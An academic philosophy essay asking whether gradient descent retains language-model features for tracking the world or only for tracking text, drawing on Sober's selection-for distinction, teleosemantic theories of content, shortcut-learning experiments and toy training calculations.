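# Selection for and selection of: does gradient descent keep features because they track the world or because they track text?

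## Sober's distinction and the question about trained networks

The philosopher of biology Elliott Sober introduced the terms "selection for" and "selection of" in *The Nature of Selection* (1984) to separate two things people can mean when they say that natural selection favoured a trait. There is selection for a trait when it helps its bearers survive and reproduce, whereas selection of a trait requires only that its bearers do well, whether or not the trait helped. For example, every animal whose heart pumps blood also has a heart that makes a thumping noise, but hearts presumably spread because they pump blood.

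A similar question arises about large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, which acquire much of their ability from training on text. Some of a trained network's internal states may vary with facts about the world, such as which city is a country's capital. These states also vary with patterns of words, since the network receives only words. Did training keep such a state because it varies with the fact, or because it varies with the words?

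### The sorting toy

Sober's illustration was a toy that belonged to his young son. A closed cylinder holds a stack of discs with holes in them, the largest holes in the top disc and the smallest in the lowest. Balls of several sizes start at the top. When someone shakes the cylinder, each ball drops until it meets a disc whose holes are too small for it, and so the smallest balls end up at the bottom. As it happens, balls of the same size also have the same colour. In another text of 1984, from which the blog Hodges' Model (2017) reproduces the passage, Sober makes the smallest balls black and the next size up pink. (Retellings change the colours, and one turns the balls into round and square marbles. Nothing hangs on it.)

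Sober thinks it is equally correct to say that the shaking selected the black balls or that it selected the small balls, because the same balls are both. So there was selection of black balls and selection of small balls, but selection *for* smallness only. In his summary, "'Selection for' focuses on causes; 'selection of' picks out effects."

Size and colour are perfectly correlated in the toy, so examining the balls at the bottom cannot show which property got them there. That requires considering a ball that has one property without the other. *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction* (Artiga, 2011) sets out Sober's test in two parts: a small ball of another colour would still have reached the bottom, but a large black ball would not. Being black was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for reaching the bottom.

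These counterfactuals are a method for finding out which property did the work. The distinction itself is causal, and it is the causal role of size that makes the counterfactuals true. The definition that Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, repeats from his book is that there is selection for a trait in a population if and only if having the trait causes organisms to reproduce more successfully there. Selection of a trait asks for much less. It means, as Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, puts it, that individuals with the trait have a higher average fitness than individuals without it, and the word "cause" does not occur in the definition. If two traits occur in exactly the same organisms, then selection of one is always selection of the other, while there may be selection for only one of them. (The philosopher Jerry Fodor later attacked the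 distinction on just this point.)

A record of what survived is therefore a poor guide to what selection was for. There can also be selection for a property without selection of the things that have it. Jeler, in *Trait-centered vs. fitness-centered definitions of natural selection*, recalls another example from Sober's book, in which one type of animal resists predators well and disease badly, a second type resists disease well and predators badly, and the two effects cancel exactly. Neither type gains on the other, so there is no selection of either, but there is still selection for resisting predators and for resisting disease.

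Whether there is selection for a property depends on how the particular mechanism works. Colour has no effect in Sober's toy, but *From Toys to Games* (Luque 2016) describes a computer game in which it does. Blue and red balls of equal size copy themselves, with each blue ball producing two copies per generation and each red ball one. After seven generations the screen holds 547 blue balls and 53 red ones. No ball has died or got stuck, but there has been selection for being blue and none for size. A verdict about networks will therefore depend on the details of training.

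Biologists can create the missing cases experimentally. Sober suggests comparing how animals fare when their hearts thump but don't pump with how they fare when their hearts pump but the thump is muffled. If two genes always occur together, a laboratory can knock out each one separately and then both. The equivalent experiment on a network would be to train it again with one condition changed.

### Why philosophers of mind took it up

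The distinction became important outside biology because of an old puzzle about how a physical state, such as a pattern of firing in a brain, can be *about* anything. A simple proposal is that a state represents whatever causes it, but this leaves no room for mistakes. If someone glimpses crumpled paper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat, the paper has caused the "cat" state. The proposal then implies that the paper is among the things the state represents, so the observer was right. *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that gives this example, surveys a family of theories that try to avoid this problem.

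Teleological theories appeal to functions because a thing can have a function and fail to perform it. On the usual account, a trait's function is its selected effect, the effect that explains why selection kept the trait. The heart's function is to pump, since pumping explains why there are hearts. Artiga summarizes how this applies to minds in two theses. A mental state R represents a state of affairs S if and only if the mechanism that produces R has the function of producing it when S obtains. The mechanism has that function if and only if selection favoured it *because* it produced R when S obtained. The correlation can be loose, since R only has to raise the probability of S, so that P(S | R) > P(S), but S must also have mattered to the organism's success. R can therefore occur without S, even often, and still represent S, because it was selected for tracking S.

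Most of the weight falls on the "because", and that is Sober's "for".

The standard test case is the leopard frog, which shoots out its tongue at anything small and dark that moves past at the right distance and speed. It cannot tell a fly from a pellet by sight. In the environment where frogs evolved, a moving dark speck was usually a fly, and a fly is food. Philosophers assume for simplicity that frogs eat nothing else. The state that triggers the tongue was therefore correlated with specks, flies and food, and the question is which of them it represents. The answer determines what counts as an error. A frog that snaps at a pellet has misrepresented it if the state means "fly", but not if it means "small dark moving thing".

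Defenders of teleological theories disagree about what the frog's state represents. Ruth Millikan says it represents food, since the state helped to feed ancestral frogs only when food was there. Karen Neander says it represents something small, dark and moving. She argues that the frog's visual system was never sensitive to nutritional value, so selection cannot have favoured that sensitivity. Kim Sterelny has said it represents a fly.

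Many have applied Sober's test to the frog, in what critics named the target of selection argument. But the frog differs from the toy in a way that will matter a good deal for networks. The colour of a ball contributed nothing to its fall, whereas the speck's darkness and motion did contribute to the frog's meal, because the frog got fed by responding to dark moving specks. Since the speck's appearance and the food both played a causal role, an appeal to selection for does not by itself settle what the frog's state represents, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out.

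Fred Dretske, another founder of the approach, had a starker case, which is also closer to a language model than the toy is. Certain ocean bacteria cannot live in oxygen-rich water. They carry tiny magnets that line up with the earth's magnetic field and so steer them down into the oxygen-free sediment. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them upwards to their deaths. The magnets could then be giving either a false sign of where the sediment is or a correct sign of local magnetic north. Selection for indicating the sediment was also selection for indicating north, since the magnets indicated the sediment by indicating north. Philosophers call this the problem of distal content, which is to determine whether a state at the end of a causal chain represents a far (distal) link or a near (proximal) one.

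### From the world to the network

A language model starts out as a next-token predictor. Software first cuts the training text, or corpus, into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for every token that might come next, and the training program checks what probability it gave to the one that actually did. The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of that probability:

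loss = −log p(actual next token | preceding tokens)

If the network gives the right token a probability of 0.5, the loss is about 0.69 (using natural logarithms), and if it gives a probability of 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. The program then adjusts each of the network's weights, which are its internal numbers, slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over the whole corpus. This procedure is gradient descent, and engineers call this stage pre-training. In post-training, they adjust the network further with instructions, ratings or rewards, so that something besides predicting the next token of a corpus counts as success.

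The formula for the training loss contains tokens and probabilities, but not Poland or any other country. This suggests that gradient descent keeps features because they track text, but it doesn't settle the question by itself. Reproductive success is a count of offspring, not flies, and nobody concludes from this that flies played no part in shaping the frog's eye.

A network turns incoming tokens into output probabilities through many layers of intermediate values, called activations. Here, a feature is a pattern or direction in these activations that varies with something and affects later computation. The second condition is needed because a pattern that no later step depended on could not have lowered the loss. If such a pattern survived training, it would have done so as a by-product, like the blackness of the balls.

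Warsaw is the capital of Poland, and people who live there, report from it, or look it up write sentences that reflect what they have learned. Some of those sentences end up in a corpus, the corpus is split into tokens, and the tokens drive the network's activations. Any covariation between a feature and the seat of the Polish government therefore has to pass through writers and their words. That covariation can fail because writers make mistakes, lie, and write novels, and because whoever assembles the corpus leaves things out.

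### Three things a feature might track

Suppose researchers find a feature that is strongly active when a network processes "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" and barely active for "Kraków is the capital of Poland", and that later computation uses it to predict what comes next. Suppose also that gradient descent is a kind of selection, which is open to dispute. What does the feature track that explains why training kept it?

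One candidate is a *surface cue*, a particular word or phrase that helps predict the next token. "Warsaw" appears near "capital of Poland" far more often than "Kraków" does, and a feature that responded only to this pairing would lower the loss on many sentences. It would also be active for "Warsaw is not the capital of Poland", and it would miss a passage that conveyed that Warsaw is the capital without using the phrase.

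Another is a *latent variable* of the text, a hidden variable of the process that generated the words. No single phrase reveals it, but one can infer it from many cues together. Here it would be something like which city the writer believes, or pretends, is Poland's capital. The cues include embassy addresses, accounts of where parliament met, and news reports that use "Warsaw" to mean the Polish government. A feature that tracked this variable would carry over to wordings it had never been trained on. In a novel where Poland is ruled from Kraków, the feature would indicate Kraków, because that is what predicts the novel's next words.

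The last candidate is the *distal state*, the state of the world that the text is about. Here it is the fact that the government of Poland sits in Warsaw, which is true whatever anyone writes.

In ordinary text the three mostly occur together. Warsaw's being the capital explains why writers treat it as the capital, which in turn explains why the phrases occur. A feature that covaries with one will therefore tend to covary with the others, and training can keep a feature that tracks all three, just as the bottom disc holds balls that are both small and black. Everyone can accept that there is selection *of* such a feature. The open question is what it was selected *for*. We can ask this without deciding whether the feature represents anything, although anyone who accepts a teleological theory will want to draw a conclusion about representation from the answer. The answer may also include more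 than one candidate, as it seems to for the bacteria.

Sober's two-part test applies more easily to some of these pairs than to others. An experimenter can separate a surface cue from a latent variable by editing the training corpus. One could delete every sentence that puts "Warsaw" next to "capital", keep those that mention the embassies and the parliament, and train again to see whether the feature still forms. One could also keep the phrase but scatter it among passages with nothing else about Polish government.

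To separate the latent variable from the distal state, we have to change either the world or what people write and hold the other fixed. If the government had moved to Kraków but everyone had kept writing "Warsaw", the corpus would be identical, and training on it from the same starting point with the same settings would produce the same network. If the government had stayed in Warsaw but all the writers had switched to "Kraków", we would expect the feature to follow the writers. It is harder than anything in the toy to decide whether this shows that training never selects for tracking the world, or only that it selects for tracking the world by way of what people write.

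## How gradient descent keeps a feature, and whether that is selection

Training changes a network in very many small steps that all follow the same rule. Whether a feature survives depends on that rule, so it helps to examine one step before asking whether the word "selection" fits.

### One update

Suppose a network has received the words "Warsaw is the capital of" and the next token in the corpus is "Poland". In the *forward pass*, each layer multiplies the values it receives by its weights and sends the results on to the next layer, and the last layer gives the probabilities. If "Poland" gets 0.2, the loss is about 1.6. The program then works back through the layers and calculates, for each weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight alone were slightly larger. Together these numbers make up the *gradient*, ∇L. Finally, the program changes all the weights at once:

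θ ← θ − η∇L

Here θ stands for the weights, and η (the learning rate) is a small positive number. The rule moves each weight in whichever direction would lower the loss. In practice the program averages the gradient over a batch of passages before each step, and engineers use various refinements of the rule.

Each number in the gradient measures how the loss would change if one weight were slightly different and the others stayed the same. This is a causal effect, so in this respect gradient descent is closer to Sober's "selection for" than to his "selection of". But the gradient measures the effects of individual weights, and we want to know what a feature tracks.

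A feature depends on two sets of weights. Its incoming weights determine when it is active, and its outgoing weights determine how it affects later layers. An update strengthens the feature if a stronger response, or a stronger influence on later layers, would have lowered the loss on the current batch. It leaves the feature unchanged if the relevant part of the gradient is zero, for example because no path leads from the feature to the output. It weakens the feature if the gradient from the batch pushes those weights towards zero.

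Many training programs also erode weights directly, through *weight decay*. At each step they shrink every weight by a small fraction, whatever the gradient is:

θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ − η∇L

The number λ sets the strength of the decay. If ηλ is 0.0001, a weight that receives no gradient keeps about 37% of its size after 10,000 steps and less than 0.005% after 100,000. With weight decay, a weight stays large only as long as the loss keeps pushing it away from zero. Without decay, a weight that was useful early in training but has become redundant can keep its size indefinitely.

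### Two inputs with the same information

A very small model shows how this rule divides the work between correlated cues. The model has two inputs, 2x and x, and has to output x. Its output is w₁·2x + w₂·x, and the loss is half the squared error. Write e for the error, the target minus the output. Then each step adds η·2x·e to w₁ and η·x·e to w₂, so w₁ always changes by twice as much. With x = 1 and η = 0.1, training from zero goes like this:

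| Step | w₁ | w₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.175 | 0.875 |
| limit | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1 |

At the end of training, the first input supplies 0.8 of the output and the second supplies 0.2. Both inputs are causes of the model's success, since removing either would make the output wrong. Each input determines x exactly, so the first is no better a guide to the target than the second. The split comes only from the inputs' scale. If the first input were 10x, it would supply about 99% of the output.

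If we remove the first input and train again, w₂ goes to 1, and if we remove the second instead, w₁ goes to 0.5. The model is perfect in both cases, so each input is sufficient for success and neither is necessary. Sober's test gave a different result for the colour of the balls in his toy, which was neither necessary nor sufficient. Here, the answer to "what was the model trained to use?" is a matter of degree.

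The starting point matters too. Any weights with 2w₁ + w₂ = 1 give zero loss, so if training starts at w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1, the gradient is zero and the weights don't change. The first input then has no effect on the output. Weak weight decay removes this dependence on the starting point. It shrinks w₂ while the remaining error pushes w₁ up, until the weights settle very close to 0.4 and 0.2, the zero-loss solution with the smallest weights.

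Now suppose the model also computes a side value, g = 3w₁x, and sends it nowhere. As w₁ rises from 0 to 0.4, g comes to vary perfectly with x, but deleting g would not change any output. It is a by-product of w₁, which the model uses for something else. Weight decay won't remove g, because w₁ is its only weight and the loss keeps w₁ from shrinking to zero. So finding that a pattern in a network's activations varies with a fact about the world does not show that training kept the pattern for that reason. Researchers have to alter the pattern and see whether the outputs change.

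Unlike the thump of a heart, a by-product in a network can also become something the network uses. If an adjustable weight connected the by-product g to the output, each training step would change that weight by η·g·e, and the network would start to use g while some error remained.

### Ease of learning and predictive value

Both inputs in the small model predicted the target perfectly. Real cues also differ in how often they are right, and the cue that is easiest to learn may not be the most predictive. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) varied these two properties separately. They call the share of examples on which a cue alone gives the right label its *predictivity*, and the ease with which a network can extract the cue its *availability*. Each artificial example had one of two labels and contained two cues, blended into a list of 100 numbers.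 The "core" cue gave the right label 90% of the time. The "shortcut" cue did so no more often than that, but the researchers multiplied it by a larger factor before blending. They then measured how much more a trained network relied on the shortcut than a statistically optimal classifier would.

When the two cues were equally predictive, networks favored the more available one. If the shortcut was available enough, they relied on it even when it was less predictive than the core cue. When the shortcut was 64 times as strong as the core cue and right 85% of the time, deeper networks were more biased toward it.

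Linear models showed little bias in this experiment because the cues were only partly correlated. Such cues have one best linear combination, and a linear model that trains for long enough will reach it whatever the scales are. In the earlier linear model with the 80–20 split, the two inputs were exact copies up to scale, so infinitely many solutions fitted the data perfectly and scale determined which one the model learned. In nonlinear networks, availability can outweigh the evidence in the data.

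Hermann and colleagues found the same in photographs. They trained an image classifier to tell waterbirds from landbirds and varied how often the background matched the bird. As the background became a better predictor, the classifier did worse on birds with mismatched backgrounds, by more than the background's predictive value justified. Accuracy on those birds rose when the researchers made the backgrounds smaller or removed their colour, even though the background still matched the bird just as often.

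One cue can completely determine a network's output. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment by Shah and colleagues, who joined two pictures into one image. One class paired a handwritten 0 with a car, and the other paired a handwritten 1 with a truck. Either half was enough to tell the classes apart, but the networks' answers depended entirely on the digit, and replacing the vehicle made no difference. The 2026 paper's analysis of the most important components of the weights found that networks do pick up the vehicle half, so a cue may leave a trace in a network without affecting its answers.

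The number of training examples that contain a cue also matters. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, split a network's error into independent components, each of which shrinks during training in proportion to e^(−ηλᵢt). Here λᵢ is a learning speed, unrelated to weight decay. In their analysis of linear networks, cues shared by a large group of examples have a large λᵢ, so the network learns them first. These cues also keep a larger weight after training, provided that the examples within each group vary. This is consistent with Hermann and colleagues' result about linear models, because they measured bias against the statistical optimum, and the solution that Lim and colleagues analyse is itself the best linear fit.

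The cue a network relies on most can change during training. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, trained networks on coloured digits whose colour was a convenient but misleading cue to the label. The networks picked up colour quickly and came to rely mainly on the digit's shape only later. Adding noise to the images increased the networks' reliance on colour, and smaller batches reduced it.

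*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) argues that the amount of data also affects which features are learned. It treats learning as minimizing the total number of bits needed to describe a rule and to describe the data given that rule. Only the description of the data gets longer with more examples. For instance, a subtle rule that takes 1,000 bits more to describe than a crude one, but saves a tenth of a bit per example, gives a shorter total description once there are more than 10,000 examples. More data can therefore rule out a trivial shortcut. It can also lead to learning a complex but unreliable cue, in which case less data would have been better.

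Availability is hard to define, which is a weakness of this research. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) adopts Hermann and colleagues' terms and notes the difficulty. If "available" just means "easy for networks to use", then availability cannot explain why networks use a feature. Experimenters avoid this circular definition by choosing in advance a property they expect to matter, such as a cue's scale or, in *Sometimes less is more*, the number of bits that an artificial cue combines.

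In the Warsaw example, the pairing of "Warsaw" with "capital of Poland" is presumably far more available than the latent variable, which must be inferred from many cues. Training could favour the pairing even where the latent variable predicts better, though a large corpus should make the latent variable more worth learning. These experiments used images and artificial data with fixed labels, so they can't establish what happens in a model that predicts text, but they do show that a feature's survival depends on more than how well it predicts.

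### One network and no offspring

Several writers assume that training is selection. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) calls it a form of artificial selection, in which weight configurations that reduce prediction error are more likely to be kept. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) reports that the philosophers Mollo and Millière hold that training is selection through learning and gives functions to a model's internal states.

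One objection to calling gradient descent selection is that a training run contains only one network. The biologist Richard Lewontin's standard conditions for natural selection require individuals that differ, survive and reproduce at different rates, and pass on their characteristics to their offspring, but a network in training has no other networks to compete with and no offspring. Engineers may train several networks and keep the best, which is selection in the ordinary sense, but it happens between runs. The question here is whether selection also happens within a run.

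In *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, Arthur (2026) argues that selection needs neither a population nor reproduction. He imagines a combination lock with 23 wheels, each showing a letter, that has to spell a particular phrase. At one random guess per second, finding the phrase would take about 10²⁵ years. If each wheel stays put once it shows the right letter, the search takes about ten minutes. There is only one lock, and nothing copies it. In Arthur's account, a system undergoes cumulative selection if its features vary randomly, some of its states last longer than others, and a state's persistence is similar to that of the states just before it.

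He counts neural networks among his examples, but gradient descent doesn't easily fit the requirement that variation be *random*. The lock's wheels spin at random, and the lock improves because the right letters stay. In training, the program calculates which small change would lower the loss and makes it, without first trying worse changes and discarding them. Biologists explain adaptation by selection because mutations don't tend to be the ones an organism needs. If the changes made in training already point towards improvement, selection seems to have little left to explain.

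One reply is that the randomness comes at the start, when engineers give a new network random weights. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) describes gradient descent as a strongly directed selection process that acts on this initial variety, amplifying useful patterns and weakening the rest. This description fits features that exist in rough form from the beginning, but it fits less well when training builds new ones.

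I think the defender can give a better reply without appealing to randomness, by pointing out that the gradient guides only the next small change to the weights.

The gradient gives the tiny change that would lower the loss now and contains no information about the finished feature. A detector for Poland's capital forms over many thousands of steps because each partial version lowers the loss a little and later steps build on it. The effects of earlier versions therefore help explain why the finished feature exists, which is the kind of explanation people want from an appeal to selection.

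Li and colleagues model the training examples as a population of players. Each example's strategy is to push the network towards either the shortcut or the reliable cue, and its payoff is the resulting drop in its own loss. They derive that updates on the full dataset favour the shortcut, while updates on small batches favour the reliable cue. But they assume that the two cues have separate subnetworks and that strategies spread according to their payoffs, so their model can be used to analyse training as selection, though it can't establish that training is selection.

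### Growth and elimination

The philosopher Justin Garson developed the most useful test while writing about brains. In *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain* (2012), he holds that a trait's function is the activity that contributed to its differential reproduction *or its differential retention* within a biological population. Synapses, the connections between nerve cells, don't reproduce, but some last while others disappear.

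Retention alone does not give a trait a function. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, but nobody thinks their hardness has a function. Garson's answer is that the rocks don't form a population, because they don't affect each other's chances of persisting, as members of a population do.

Garson uses this to separate two ways in which brains develop. In *neural selection*, the brain produces a surplus of synapses, and some survive at the expense of others. The classic evidence comes from kittens, in which about 80% of the cells in the visual cortex normally respond to both eyes. If experimenters keep one eye closed for the first months, most cells end up responding only to the open eye. But kittens raised in complete darkness keep roughly the normal pattern, so the closed eye's connections are lost through competition with the open eye's, not just through disuse. In *neural construction*,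 activity makes synapses grow where the brain needs them, and this growth doesn't require other synapses to be lost. Garson thinks that selection creates new functions, while construction at best amplifies existing ones.

Gradient descent resembles both. Its growth is directed, as in construction, but features also affect each other's growth because they share an error. In the two-input model, w₂ stops at 0.2 because the first input has already removed most of the error that would have pushed it higher. Without the first input, w₂ would have reached 1. Neuroscientists suspect that synapses compete for a limited supply of a growth factor, and in the model the limited supply is the error.

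Garson requires a difference in fitness as well as interaction, and measures a synapse's fitness by its disposition to persist. Plain gradient descent from zero doesn't meet the fitness requirement, because both weights grow and neither is lost. With weight decay, an established weight can shrink because another can serve much of the same function. In the run that started with w₂ at 1, w₂ ended near 0.2, which is close to what happens to the closed eye's synapses.

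Something similar may happen in larger networks. Beckmann and Queloz describe *grokking*, in which a network seems for a long time only to memorize its training examples, then suddenly starts to handle new ones. Its internal complexity usually drops at the same time, as if a more compact solution had replaced the memorized material. Weight decay would favour the compact solution wherever it needs smaller weights.

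So training with weight decay passes Garson's test at least in part, and the same mixture occurs in brains. In the kittens, the closed eye's nerve fibres retreat while those of the open eye grow longer than normal. But the test may be too easy for a network to pass. Francis Crick complained that almost any theory of brain development could count as a theory of synaptic selection. Garson answered that many synapses never affect each other, so they don't belong to the same population. But nearly all the weights in a network contribute to the same loss, so almost everything in it belongs to one population. Whether a feature underwent selection then depends on whether some features persisted at the expense of others.

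There are also doubts about the theory itself. Garson's 2012 definition refers to *biological* populations, which would exclude networks, though the later version that Bourrat (2021) quotes omits the word. Roloff objects that functions based on mere persistence are at best a marginal case, because they explain little.

Someone who rejects Garson's extension could turn to Ruth Millikan's *derived* functions, which Roloff discusses in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*. Suppose a chameleon produces a colour pattern that no chameleon has ever had. Selection never acted on that pattern, but it inherits the function of concealing the animal from the mechanism that produced it. A feature might likewise inherit a function from the training program that produced it. Garson worries that it can be unclear which mechanism, with which function, is the relevant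 one. This worry is serious here because engineers built the program to predict tokens, but wanted token prediction for the sake of something else, such as answering questions correctly. Each of these purposes would give the feature a different function, and none explains why training kept it.

### Feedback, recruitment and retention

Two other accounts of learning don't require a population. On Nicholas Shea's account, in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), natural selection can *stabilise* a system's behaviour, but so can learning from feedback, when producing an outcome makes the system more disposed to produce it again. Gradient descent fits this description easily, since the loss is the feedback. Williams, another philosopher, has applied the idea to language models. Stabilisation applies primarily to what a system does, such as giving high probabilities to the right tokens,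 so an account of what a particular feature tracks must also explain how the feature contributes to that behaviour.

Fred Dretske explains this second step in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). Suppose a rat learns to press a lever when it hears a tone, because pressing then brings food. Some state in its brain already indicated the tone. Learning connects that state to the movement because of what the state indicates. Dretske calls this recruitment.

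Gradient descent recruits features in almost the same way. Let a be a feature's activity and v the weight that connects it to the score of some token. Each step adds η·a·e to v, where e is now 1 if that token came next and 0 if not, minus the probability the network gave it. Averaged over many passages, v grows if the feature tends to be active when the network gives that token too little probability. Training recruits the feature because its activity covaries with the remaining error. The main difference from Dretske's picture is that training also adjusts the feature's incoming weights, so it improves the indicator while connecting it.

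The e in this formula is an error about tokens, which is the best starting point for the text-only view. But the formula does not show why the feature covaries with the error. If they covary because Warsaw is the capital and writers know it, then Warsaw's being the capital is part of the explanation too, as the sediment was for the bacteria.

A sceptic can accept all of this and still deny that training is selection. If the sceptic is right, we can't assign functions to features just by applying a theory of selected effects, and it becomes harder to say that a feature misrepresents something when it is active in the wrong place. But we can still ask whether a feature's covariation with some state of affairs caused training to keep it. For the two-input model, we could answer that question by removing an input and training again, which didn't require a population or offspring. "Selected for"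 can then be shorthand for "kept because", though a feature's retention, like the small model's output, may have more than one cause, and some may contribute more than others.

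## The view that features are selected only for tracking text

Each update in pre-training is driven by the model's error in predicting tokens. Some philosophers conclude that pre-training keeps features only because they track text. On this view, if a feature also varies with which city is the seat of the Polish government, that is a by-product, like the colour of the balls in Sober's toy. The view allows for sophisticated features. A feature might combine hints from a whole page, and training might still have kept it only because it helped to predict the next word.

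### One corpus, two worlds

The most general argument for this view starts from what the training program receives. It receives a corpus, some settings such as the learning rate, and a random seed, which is a number that fixes the initial weights and the order of the passages. Together these determine the trained network:

final weights = T(corpus, settings, seed)

Facts about the world can affect the trained network only by affecting the corpus. If two worlds produce the same corpus, training with the same settings and seed gives the same network in both (leaving aside rounding differences between computers). Any feature that forms in one world also forms in the other, even if the feature varies with some fact in only one of them.

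Imagine a corpus in which each passage is about a different bridge. Each bridge is either open or closed, with equal probability. A passage consists of three reports, each a single word, "open" or "closed". Each report is right with probability 0.9, and the reporters make their mistakes independently. If the first two reports are both "open", the probability that the third is "open" too is

(0.9³ + 0.1³) / (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.73 / 0.82 ≈ 0.89

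This is slightly below 0.9 because the first two reports may both be wrong.

A network that ignores the earlier reports and gives each word a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69 on the third report. It can reduce the loss to 0.47 by using only the second report, and to 0.41 by using both the first and the second. So training favours a feature that combines the two reports, for example one that is positive after two "open" reports, negative after two "closed" reports, and zero after one of each. When the two reports agree, the sign of this feature matches the state of the bridge about 99% of the time.

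Now suppose that the reporters have never seen the bridges and are repeating rumours. Each bridge has one rumour, "open" or "closed" with equal probability, which is independent of the bridge's actual state. Each report matches the rumour with probability 0.9, again independently. Every possible passage is as probable as before. Three reports of "open" have a probability of 0.365, as do three reports of "closed", and each of the six mixed sequences has a probability of 0.045. Reporters repeating rumours are therefore just as likely to produce any given corpus as accurate reporters are. Training on the same corpus with the same seed will produce the same feature, but the feature will no longer covary with the state of the bridges.

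| First two reports | Probability that the third is "open" | Probability that the bridge is open, accurate reporters | Probability that the bridge is open, rumours |
|---|---|---|---|
| open, open | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| one of each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| closed, closed | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.5 |

Training can therefore keep a feature that doesn't vary with the bridges. Similarly, in one half of Sober's test, a small ball of another colour still reached the bottom.

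The other half of the question is whether varying with the bridges would be enough. Suppose engineers gave the network an extra input that carried the true state of each bridge. In the rumour world, the input would have no correlation with the remaining error, so on average training would give it no weight. With accurate reporters, it would gain weight, because knowing the state of the bridge would lower the average loss on the third report from 0.41 to 0.33. Whether tracking the bridges lowers the loss therefore depends on how the bridges are related to the reports. A defender of the text-only view can accept this, since the input gains weight only in the world where it helps to predict a word.

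Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, proves a general version of this point. He imagines a model that assigns a code to each possible state of the world and may give several states the same code. The lowest average loss it can reach is

H(Y | C, W) + I(Y; W | C, X)

where Y is the next token, C the context (the tokens so far), W the state of the world and X the code. The first term is the uncertainty about the next token that remains even for someone who knows the state of the world. The second is the information about the next token that the model lost by merging states. In the simplest case, a single report with no context, a model that merges "bridge open" with "bridge closed" has a loss of 0.325 + 0.368 = 0.693 if the reporters are accurate. If they are repeating rumours, merging the two states costs nothing.

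The second term is zero exactly when the model merges only states that give the same next-token probabilities in almost every training context. The simplest code with no avoidable loss also merges *all* such states, so it discards every difference in the world that doesn't affect the text. Dalla Riva adds that a preference for simple codes tends to remove the distinctions that help prediction least. This is a theorem about the best possible predictor, and he doesn't claim that gradient descent will reach it. His experiments support the mathematics in small models, but their "world states" are the languages of translated books. A language is a property of the text, so these experiments can't separate text from world the way the bridges do.

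Dalla Riva counts cultural and informational states as states of the world, which would include a rumour. In the rumour world, the feature's sign agrees with the rumour 99% of the time when the first two reports agree, so the feature still matches something other than the words on the page. The example therefore separates the feature from the distal state, but training may still have kept the feature for tracking a latent variable of the text.

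Now suppose a machine prints the eight possible passages at random, with the same probabilities as before but with no bridge or rumour influencing its output. The corpus has the same distribution, so training will build the same feature, and the feature will lower the loss by exactly as much, even though there is no longer a latent variable for it to match.

On the text-only view, training keeps the feature because it helps to predict the third report, as it does in all three worlds. Comparing the worlds can't establish this explanation without a further premise, because it shows only that the same feature could have formed without any bridges. The bridges may still have played a part where the reporters were looking at them, just as a candle can cause a house fire that a faulty wire could also have started.

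### Probable continuations and false ones

Iwan Williams (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about pre-training by asking what counts as success in it. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* starts from a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Two English speakers on separate desert islands talk by telegraph through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually starts answering one of the islanders itself. Its replies are plausible, but it has never encountered a coconut and has no way to connect the signal "coconut" with one. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on text can't learn what words mean.

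Williams doesn't accept that this rules out representing the world. He defines success using Shea's account of how feedback stabilizes behaviour. An outcome is successful if outcomes of that kind helped to establish the behaviour, so a frog that catches a pellet has failed, because catching pellets didn't help to establish the behaviour.

In pre-training the feedback is the loss, so Williams concludes that pre-training stabilizes a disposition to produce *probable* continuations. In a large and decent corpus, probable continuations are often true, but the updates don't depend on whether they are true.

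Suppose that, in some corpus, 60% of the sentences that begin "The capital of Australia is" continue with "Sydney" and 40% continue with "Canberra", which is correct. A network that gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.6 and "Canberra" 0.4 will have an average loss of about 0.67 on these sentences. A network that gives "Canberra" 0.9 and "Sydney" 0.1 will have an average loss of about 1.42. Gradient descent will move the better-informed network towards the worse-informed one. (In a real corpus, the rest of the passage often shows whether the writer knows any geography, and a good network will use that.)

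Williams's main example is about Poland. A trained model answers "Warsaw" when someone asks for the capital. Then the capital officially moves to Kraków. Nobody retrains the model, the news spreads slowly, and for a while most people go on completing "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw". If the model's task is to name the capital, its answer has become wrong. If its task is to give the most probable next word, the answer is as good as before. The model is the same and so is its output, and only the standard of success differs. Since pre-training applied the second standard, Williams says that a model with no further training has the task of predicting probable tokens. (Post-training can give it other tasks, in his view.)

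In this Kraków case, the network already exists when the government moves, and the question is whether the network is now making a mistake. The text-only view has the odd consequence that a feature that helps the model answer "Warsaw" isn't malfunctioning after the move, and wouldn't have been malfunctioning even if everyone had always been wrong about the capital.

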